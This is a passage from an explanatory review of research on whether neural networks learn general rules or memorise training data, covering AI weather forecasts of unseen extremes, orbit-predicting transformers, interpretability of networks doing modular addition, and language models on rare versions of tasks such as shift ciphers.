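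Stronger tropical cyclones have lower pressure at their centres. From the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, the team removed every global snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This took out a quarter of the data and nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 on the five-category scale. The team also prepared four other training sets for comparison. They trained five networks on each of the five sets, 25 in all, with different random starting weights. They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, each with a pressure below 970 hPa.

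| Training data | Forecasts for Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Storms intensify, though somewhat too little |
| A random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
| Strong storms removed everywhere | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed in the western Pacific only | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Strong storms removed in the North Atlantic only | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

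In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Networks trained on strong storms predicted this about a day late, and nearly all of their forecasts reached Category 5. In every forecast from the networks trained without such storms, Lee first weakened and then slowly recovered to a moderate Category 3, and a forecaster would have had no indication that anything was wrong.

The same networks did even worse when the forecast started after a storm had already passed the 988 hPa threshold. They predicted that the storm would weaken, as if returning to the range covered by their training data. The predictions of Kang and colleagues' image networks similarly moved towards a typical answer as inputs became less like those used in training.

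Standard tests did not reveal the problem. The networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, on Category 1 and 2 storms, and even on the paths of the Category 5 storms. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

### Why deletion is better evidence

If FourCastNet made larger errors on Category 5 storms than on Category 1 storms, that alone would not show that the cause was the rarity of Category 5 storms in its training data. Strong storms may be harder for any method to predict, because they intensify quickly and their most violent winds occupy a small area. Networks also tend to blur small features, which lowers the peaks of extreme events even when the training data contain plenty of them.

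The deletion experiment uses the same test storms, network design and training procedure throughout, so none of these can explain the difference. The networks trained on a random three-quarters of the data rule out the amount of data as the cause, and the five random starts make chance an unlikely explanation. Ahdritz and colleagues similarly removed whole classes of protein structure from their training data, and their network still did well, so the result here wasn't inevitable.

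The experiment was limited to one network design and one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to fail too, but have not shown this. The gap between training and test storms was also wide. The forecasts went several hectopascals beyond any tropical storm in the training data, so the networks might have correctly forecast a storm that narrowly broke the record.

### Learning from storms elsewhere

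Networks trained without the strong storms of just one ocean basin could evidently use what they had learned about the others. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on everything. When the team removed strong tropical cyclones everywhere, the data still contained plenty of equally low pressures from storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help. Those storms form differently, and their winds are much less closely related to their pressure. A tropical cyclone can therefore be more similar to one in another ocean than to a storm outside the tropics with the same pressure.

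In April 2024, a storm brought 60 mm of rain to the Dubai area in 12 hours, when the highest value there in the AI models' training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI models GraphCast and AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm quite accurately. Similar storms with as much rain or more had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. Sun and colleagues call learning from those storms "translocation", as opposed to extrapolating from weaker local ones.

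To test this, they continued GraphCast's training on altered data in which similar storms outside the Dubai area never brought more than 30 mm of rain. The new forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, although the predicted winds and pressures remained accurate. This is good evidence that training on other regions affects the forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate, because any model, however good at extrapolation, would predict less rain after training on many storms whose rainfall had been artificially capped at 30 mm.

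The team also points to five storms with more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours, for which GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm. But the training data contained similar storms with up to 126 mm, so a failure to extrapolate can't explain these errors. The team attributes at least some of the underestimation to blurring.

They suggest that storms from different regions may lie close together in the network's representation space, so that translocation would be interpolation. They have not tested this, but if it is true, the results would be compatible with the direct-fit hypothesis.

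### Records for heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three existing AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on many more events. They compared them with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. They counted a value as a record if it went beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for that grid cell and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. An earlier version of the paper appeared in August 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

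The AI models were usually more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on all three kinds of record at almost every forecast length, with the widest gap in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records and made the ones they did forecast too mild. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, while HRES's errors on cold records hardly changed. The pattern was the same in 2018. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks behave as if they had a soft upper limit near the most extreme value in training.

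Wessel and colleagues object that the two kinds of forecast are made for different purposes. Models such as GraphCast are trained to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose 34, 36 and 38 °C are equally likely, and the existing record is 37 °C. The forecast that minimises squared error is 36 °C, which will miss every new record on such days by 2 °C, even if those probabilities are the best anyone could estimate. HRES calculates one possible outcome instead of aiming for the average.

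This could also explain the straight line. If temperatures and forecasts follow bell curves, even a perfect forecast of the average will fall short on extreme days by

average shortfall = (1 − R²) × (observed temperature − normal temperature)

where R² is the share of the temperature's variation that the forecast accounts for. With R² = 0.9, the forecast is on average 1 °C too low on days 10 °C above normal and 1.5 °C too low on days 15 °C above normal. The error grows steadily without any upper limit, so a straight line is not enough to show that there is one.

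### Comparing ensembles with ensembles

Ensembles largely avoid this problem because they represent the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues therefore compared FGN and GenCast with ECMWF's ensemble on heat records in 2022. One of their measures was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 otherwise).

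| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | Records above every member | Error of the ensemble average on records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | – | 39–45% | 2.8–4.1 °C |
| ECMWF, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 1.4–2.9 °C |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | 1.4–2.9 °C |
| FGN | 24% | 9–17% | 1.4–2.9 °C |

The last two columns cover forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. The lower error range is for the three ensembles combined. A simple statistical correction removed most of the physics-based ensemble's missed records, so its raw results are a weak baseline. The AI ensembles still beat the corrected version on the Brier score.

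HRES had a much lower error on records than the average of ECMWF's ensemble, although both come from the same physics-based system. This supports the objection, since it shows that a gap like the one Zhang and colleagues found can appear between two physics-based forecasts.

Averaging probably doesn't explain the whole result. It should matter least one or two days ahead, when the outcome is fairly certain, but the gap was widest then. Raising or lowering all of a model's forecasts should offset some of the pull towards the average. HRES was still better at telling record events from others after this adjustment. The newer AI models may be better, or the difference may depend on which data the forecasts are checked against.

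That choice matters a great deal for records, because ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI ensembles clearly did better when judged against the operational analysis, which was part of their training data. Against ERA5, the results were mixed. The AI ensembles also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where FGN improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days.

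Wessel and colleagues studied one variable in one year, and they acknowledge that AI models may still have trouble extrapolating. Both studies also define records locally. A July temperature that breaks the record in London would be ordinary in Seville, so a network could forecast many of these records by translocation, applying what it learned from other places. Local records are therefore a weaker test of extrapolation than storms removed from the training data worldwide.

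The newer models' results are less favourable for cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The AI models' storms were similar in intensity to those in ERA5, which itself underestimates cyclone winds, even though the developers had later trained both models on stronger winds. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather predicts storm paths better than physics-based models overall but does worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

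### Disturbing a trained network

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) looked for signs of physics in Pangu-Weather. They gave it the average weather of a season, which is smoother than any real day in its training data, and kept this state steady by subtracting the change the network predicted for it. Then they added a local disturbance and observed how it spread. They expected an immediate worldwide response, because nothing in the training ruled that out.

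Instead, the effects spread outwards much as theory predicts. In one test, the researchers created a region of low pressure about 5 km up and left the air at rest. The wind began to blow towards the low, reaching about 5 metres per second after one hour and 10 after three. By six hours it had turned clockwise and blew nearly along the lines of equal pressure, as expected from the Earth's rotation in the Northern Hemisphere. In another test, low-pressure systems over the tropical Atlantic grew into hurricanes if they started deeper than about 5 hPa, while weaker ones did not intensify. When the researchers removed all moisture from the air, a disturbance that had previously grown rapidly decayed.

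These results are hard to explain if Pangu-Weather only looks up similar weather maps. But Hakim and Masanam judged the responses mostly by their general form and didn't run the same tests on a physics-based model. They also didn't test whether Pangu-Weather could forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. A network could respond sensibly to ordinary disturbances and still fail on a Category 5 storm if it had never trained on a strong one.

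Other evidence suggests that these networks learn only some of the physics. In a real cyclone, the inward pull of the low pressure almost balances the outward effects of the curving wind and the Earth's rotation. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not it had trained on strong storms. Only the versions trained on strong storms forecast the intensification well, so their better forecasts did not come from getting this balance right. Chalumeau and colleagues, however, found that FGN closely reproduced how stronger winds tend to go with lower pressure, although its training never scored the two together.

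Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a stranger departure from physics when they trained networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. On ERA5, one such network was usefully accurate up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days forwards. A physics-based simulation run backwards quickly breaks down, because processes such as friction, which normally damp small disturbances, amplify them in reverse. The networks also lacked the butterfly effect, in which tiny disturbances grow very fast and spread to large scales.

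The researchers trace both oddities to training data that leave out small, fast processes. A network can learn how these processes usually affect the large-scale weather without also learning how they amplify errors. The version of Pangu-Weather with a 24-hour time step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with a 1-hour step did so for only two days, although its small errors grew more realistically. If this account is right, it partly explains why the networks are so accurate, and it means that a more physically realistic network can make worse forecasts. It is easier to check whether a network has recovered an underlying law when the law is simple, as it is for planetary orbits.

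### Hybrid models and simulated storms

Zhang and colleagues recommend hybrid models, in which neural networks replace only some parts of a physics-based model or are trained to respect physical laws. Another kind of hybrid, described in *Improving Typhoon Predictions by Integrating Data-Driven Machine Learning Models with Physics Models* (2024), combines Pangu-Weather with a physics-based typhoon model. This combination makes sense if AI models are better at predicting the large-scale winds that steer a storm and physics-based models are better at predicting its strength. However, Sun and colleagues warn that hybrids need rigorous testing before anyone assumes they can forecast unseen extremes. Their wind-balance result also suggests that enforcing one physical rule may not help.

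The other main proposal is to add simulated extremes to the training data. Zhang and colleagues call this promising because FourCastNet did much better when its training data included strong cyclones. But those cyclones came from the historical record, and simulated ones may contain errors that the network would learn. Sun and colleagues note that it is unclear how to insert an artificial cyclone into a realistic global weather map.

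Storms outside the training record are becoming easier to simulate. In *Gray Swan Factory* (2026), Hakim and Agrawal made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The weather model they used let them calculate how each change would affect the outcome. The altered storm turned west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They found similar alternatives for four other hurricanes. These storms are only as believable as the model that produced them, a particular concern if that model learned from the same historical record.

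Researchers could test this remedy by extending the deletion experiment. They could replace the strong cyclones in the training data with simulated ones, retrain the network, and check whether it correctly forecasts real Category 5 storms.

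## Networks trained on problems whose laws are known: orbits and modular addition

Nobody can write down the complete rule that a protein or weather network should learn, so researchers have to infer from its errors whether it has learned one. The rule fits on one line for planets orbiting a star, and for modular addition in which sums start again from zero at 113. Researchers can train a network on such a problem, confirm that its answers are accurate, and then check whether it uses the rule. They have found an exact rule in networks trained on modular addition, but they still dispute whether a network trained on orbits had learned Newton's law of gravitation.

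### Predicting orbits

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict positions would also learn this law.

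They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded each system as a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, takes in a sequence of symbols and uses attention layers to combine information from different places in it. Here the symbols were coordinates, each rounded to one of 7,000 bins. On held-out solar systems, the predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. For predictions one step ahead, the mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than from assuming the planet stayed where it was.

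A few examples are consistent with many ways of answering new cases, and a learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some of these ways over others. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics would generalise according to a system's state, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They made 100 small datasets in which the value to predict was a simple function of this state, and fine-tuned (trained further) a separate copy of the transformer on each. If the copies generalised by state, each would give nearly the same prediction for two orbits in nearly the same state, and usually different predictions for orbits in different states. Instead, the copies often gave different predictions for orbits in similar states and similar predictions for orbits in different states.

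The team also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet. When they supplied the true force at 1% of the points on our own solar system's orbits, its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five random samples of the predictions gave five different formulas:

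| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different made-up law for each sample. The formulas may be better evidence that its force predictions were too inaccurate for any short law to fit. Three of the formulas don't include distance. The formula for sample 2 is nearly constant if the planet's mass m₁ is in solar masses, because no simulated planet had more than a thousandth of a solar mass.

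For comparison, the team gave the true state to a program that looked up the two most similar training examples and predicted the force from those. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible. But a lookup program doesn't contain a law of gravitation either. To pass this test, a network must compare orbits by the right quantities, which a direct-fit network could do without a formula.

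Predicting positions may not have required those quantities. The same team trained networks on the board game Othello, and their top-ranked moves were almost always legal. When the team fine-tuned one of the networks to reconstruct the board, it often got some of the pieces wrong, yet the reconstructed board allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network had learned enough about the board to find the legal moves, which was all its training task required.

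### Reading forces from an unchanged network

Fine-tuning changes a network, so it may destroy the knowledge that researchers are looking for. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained transformer. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal values, to predict the force, and tested it on 50 datasets with conditions outside the training range.

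| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Fine-tuning made distance and speed harder to read from the network but left mass unaffected. Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That could well explain the failure on our solar system, which has only one star. The explanation is less convincing for the larger force experiment, because Vafa and colleagues say they drew those stars' masses from a wide range.

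Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a supernova simulation that the networks had failed to learn, the probe's correlation with the true energy was about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised it to 0.71, apparently by training the network to predict the energy.

As with race in diagnostic X-ray networks, a probe that finds information about the force in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Symbolic regression on the probe's predictions also recovered Newton's law only in part, giving the term 1/r² plus a remainder involving distance and the star's mass.

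### Two past positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the training instead. They traced part of the original failure to the 7,000 bins, which turn neighbouring positions into unrelated symbols. The transformer had only roughly learned which bins lie close together, so it lacked the accurate positions needed to calculate distances. They gave their own transformers exact coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up in long forecasts.

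They then varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's law needs only two. Over a short time step Δt, a planet moves approximately according to

r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM Δt² × r(t) / |r(t)|³

where r(t) is its position relative to the star and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the motion at a constant velocity, and the last adds the star's pull. Fitting an ellipse takes more points, and extra points help to average out noise.

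The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity a linear probe could account for (1 is all of it):

| Past positions available | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions also made better forecasts, so an engineer who chose the network with the lowest error would have discarded the one closest to Newton's laws.

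In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that the transformer in the earlier study had learned Kepler's laws, and that different internal models can predict the same motion equally well. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the ellipses appeared in a redesigned network. The new simulations also gave every star the same mass, so even the Newtonian network never had to learn how mass affects the force.

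Liu expects the geometric approach to fail on chaotic motion, where Newton's law still applies. If he is right, which of these two internal models a network learns would matter most on inputs unlike the training data. He and his colleagues only speculate about this, but they could test it by adding a second star.

Other researchers build more of the physics into the network. Vafa and colleagues cite Lemos and colleagues, who recovered the law of gravitation from a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) uses networks that derive all motion from a single energy-like function. After training on simulated paths, these networks predicted forces that depend on three bodies at once, with an error of about 2%, though the test paths came from the same distribution as the training paths. These results show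 that the data can be enough to identify the force when the designer has built in some of the physics.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Addition modulo 113 uses the numbers 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 from any total of 113 or more. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them, or about 3,830. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. It soon got every training sum right but still did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

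Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network does it. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It represents the angle by its cosine and sine. Two standard identities then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle for a + b:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

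The network's middle layers calculate these approximately. Its output layer compares the combined angle with the angle of every candidate answer c, using a third identity:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) × cos wc + sin w(a + b) × sin wc

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113. The angle is then a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1, the highest value it can have. For any other candidate it is lower, because 113 is prime and k(a + b − c) can't be a multiple of it. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the results, giving some frequencies more weight than others. With equal weights, the score would be

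score(c) = sum over the frequencies k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

and the candidate with the highest score is the network's answer.

The same method works modulo 7, where 3 + 6 = 9 becomes 2. For c = 1 and k = 1, the score is cos(2π × 8/7) = 0.62.

| Candidate c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
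| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

A single frequency gives the right answer only a narrow lead. Modulo 113 with k = 1, the right answer scores 1, and the candidates on either side of it are 1/113 of a turn away, so they score cos(2π/113) = 0.998. Choosing another frequency only changes which candidates come close. With k = 14, the candidates 8 places away score 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of 113.

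The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong candidate that scores high at one frequency usually scores low at another. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, and the best wrong candidate, 16 places away from it, scores 2.59.

In exact arithmetic, the lead of 0.0015 from one frequency would be enough, but the network's cosines are only approximate, and training also rewards a large lead. To turn 0.0015 into a lead of 10, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 6,500. With five frequencies, it would need to multiply them by only about 4. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which penalises large weights, so training probably favoured using five frequencies.

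### Testing the account by altering the network

A neat description of a network could still be wrong about what matters to its answers. To test theirs, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answers higher probability.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of its 512 middle-layer neurons with simple sine and cosine formulas | 0.00000025 |
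| Keep only the five frequencies in its output | 0.00000007 |
| Replace its output with a weighted sum of the five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the five frequencies' sines and cosines from what the output layer receives | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73. The network therefore did no better than guessing without the parts described in the account, and removing most of the other parts improved it slightly. This is much stronger evidence for the account than a heat map would be.

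The researchers also tracked the five frequencies during training, which helped to explain the delay. The network memorised the training sums during the first 1,400 passes. It then gradually developed the circular method, with little effect on its answers to the other sums. It began to get those right between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

Nanda and colleagues thus found a compact rule instead of the patchwork that the direct-fit hypothesis predicts. But this isn't evidence that the network can extrapolate, because it can't accept numbers above 112, and every number from 0 to 112 almost certainly appeared in training.

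The explanation isn't needed to judge the network's reliability either, because a computer can check all 12,769 sums in a moment. It adds the reason the answers are right. It explains both the computation and the phenomenon, because the identities that describe how the network finds c also prove that c is the right sum.

### Two methods for the same sums

An explanation of one network may not apply to another that does the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention used the method above, which the paper calls the "clock". The others had constant attention, which made it harder for them to multiply cosines and sines.

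These networks also placed the numbers on circles, but then took the point halfway between the two. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12. In general, all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line a midpoint is closest to. Zhong and colleagues call this the "pizza" method because the regions around these lines look like slices. For each frequency, the score is

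|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The first factor depends on how far apart a and b are, and the second is the clock's score. The first is zero when a and b are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then the centre, where all the lines meet. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, so a single circle isn't enough to distinguish their sums. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles.

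When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in a pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong for certain values of a − b. A clock network reduced to one circle showed no such pattern. Both networks had learned the task, but their methods affected which sums they got wrong when part of the network was missing. Other networks ran several imperfect pizzas in parallel or used more complicated methods, so networks trained on modular addition don't all learn the same solution.

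### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Checking every input soon becomes impossible as problems get larger. A network that picks the largest of ten whole numbers, each between 0 and 99, has 10²⁰ possible inputs. Testing a random sample gives a statistical guarantee, such as a bound from Hoeffding's inequality. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of small transformers trained on this kind of task to prove lower bounds on their accuracy.

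*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general approach. Researchers use their explanation to write a program, called a verifier, that examines the network's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy on a stated distribution of inputs. Suppose the explanation is that attention picks out the largest number and the network then copies it to the output. The verifier might check that attention favours the larger number in every possible pair, and that the copying works for each number. That would take roughly 10,000 checks instead of 10²⁰. The verifier must use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so a vague or mistaken explanation leads to a weak guarantee.

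Gross and colleagues found that the more they understood about a network, the less computation their proofs needed. More faithful explanations also gave tighter guarantees, so the tightness of a guarantee can be used to judge the explanation behind it. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent pattern. These may largely cancel out in practice, but anyone writing a worst-case proof has to assume they add up.

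They describe this evidence as preliminary. Their networks had a single layer containing only attention, and the proofs gave no new insight into how the networks work. Still, an explanation can contribute to reliability itself in this way, which it didn't do for modular addition.

### How far this has scaled by 2026

Researchers have extended these methods more to other small problems than to larger networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied them to other group operations, which are mathematically similar to modular addition. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found similar waves in networks that add more than two numbers.

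Multiplication modulo 113 took longer to explain. Earlier analyses suggested that networks needed every frequency for it, so their method seemed different and messier. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a one-layer transformer turns multiplication into addition by treating each number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 3 is 3¹ and 6 is 3³, because 27 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. Adding the exponents gives 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 4, as does 3 × 6 = 18. When the researchers analysed the network in terms of these exponents, only a few frequencies mattered. Earlier analyses had missed this pattern because they didn't use the exponents. Failing to find a compact rule in a network is therefore fairly weak evidence that it doesn't have one.

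The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed has roughly 230,000 weights, and they note that this took a lot of manual effort. The orbit transformer is nearly 500 times larger, and researchers have so far read only a few quantities from it, without working out its whole procedure. Language models are larger still, and work cited by Vafa and colleagues found that they do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of a single method.

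## Language models on common and rare versions of a task

Developers train language models mainly to predict the next word in a large collection of text, but people use them for many other tasks, such as translation and arithmetic. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) suspected that this training would affect how models perform on those tasks too. *Embers of Autoregression* compared pairs of tasks whose rules are about equally hard but which are not equally common in text. A model that had learned the general rule should do about as well on both, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, did far better on the common versions. Newer models do much better on rare versions and on games designed to be unfamiliar, but their explanations of how they reach their answers are still unreliable.

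### Shifting letters by 13 and by 2

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. A shift of 13 turns HELLO into URYYB, and a shift of 2 turns it into JGNNQ. Decoding requires counting each letter back by the shift, which is if anything less work for 2 than for 13. But the shift of 13 is about 60 times as common in internet text as the shift of 2, because people on forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle hints.

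McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 ordinary sentences to decode at each of the 25 possible shifts, always stating the shift and showing an example. It got 82% right at a shift of 1, 76% at 3 and at least 50% at 13. At a shift of 2 it got 2% right, and it stayed below 3% at every other shift as well. The three shifts it could handle are the three most common in C4, a public collection of web text. (Explanations of ciphers often use a shift of 1, or Julius Caesar's shift of 3.)

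GPT-4's wrong answers could look correct. When decoding a shift cipher with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of the correct answer, "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

Other tasks showed the same pattern:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell a word from a list of words | Use the first letters | 76% | Use the second letters | 3% |
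| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Calculate with a given number | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Encode in Pig Latin | Add "ay" to words | 39% | Add "uv" to words | 13% |

The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the rare one has no particular use.

To check whether sorting backwards is simply harder, McCoy and colleagues also tested sorting numbers, where text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending. This makes frequency a much more convincing explanation than difficulty, at least for sorting. The team asked for answers without any working, and they claim only that rare versions are harder for these models, not that the models can't do them.

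### When the right answer is unlikely text

GPT-4 was also more accurate when the answer was a probable sentence. When each letter had been shifted by 13 places in the alphabet, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of scrambled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was an improbable one.

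McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of an output given an input to two other quantities:

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

The last factor is how common the output is in general. It wouldn't matter for a perfect decoder, because only one sentence fits a given coded message and P(input | output) is zero for all the others. An imperfect decoder leaves some probability on wrong sentences. Suppose its P(input | output) is 20 times as high for the right name as for a wrong one, but the wrong name is 100 times as common in text. The wrong name is then 5 times as probable. In one test, GPT-4 decoded the made-up name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". McCoy and colleagues claim only that the model's errors should look as if it calculated these factors, not that it does calculate them.

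This effect makes it harder to know when to trust the model. A user may know that a shift of 2 is unusual, but can't judge whether the answer is unusual without already having it. Chemists have the same problem with pose similarity.

### A model trained to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts instead of for predicting existing text, so it might have removed the dependence on common text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* by repeating part of their earlier study.

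The rare tasks had become much easier. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, and its scores within each of the other pairs were similar too. Near-perfect scores can hide a difference, so the team made two of the tasks harder. O1 sorted lists in which every word began with "i" much better into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. When the sentences were less probable, it decoded text shifted by 13 letters better than text shifted by 12.

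The number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in o1's hidden chain of thought was another measure of difficulty. For acronyms and ciphers, o1 used far more tokens on the rare version than on the common one, even though its accuracy was nearly the same. The other three pairs showed no such difference in token use.

The probability of the answer still mattered a good deal. On shift ciphers, the accuracy of o1, a model that is now two years old, ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. McCoy and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning reduces the dependence on probability but may not remove it. They suggest letting models run code as a possible remedy. A short program that shifts letters works equally well for every shift and every sentence, so the model would only have to write it correctly.

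### Networks with known training data

OpenAI hasn't published the training data of GPT-4 or o1, so McCoy and colleagues had to estimate how common each task was. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training language models from scratch on artificial data. The inputs were short strings of letters, and the tasks combined two operations. "Rotate" shifts every letter by 13 places, and "move" takes the first letter to the end. There are four ways to combine them in two steps, shown here for ABCD:

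| Task | Intermediate step | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate, then move | NOPQ | OPQN |
| Move, then rotate | BCDA | OPQN |
| Rotate twice | NOPQ | ABCD |
| Move twice | BCDA | CDAB |

The models learned to write the intermediate step before the answer. They got the whole solution right every time on combinations they had trained on. When they had trained on three combinations, they got 0.01% right on the fourth, "move twice".

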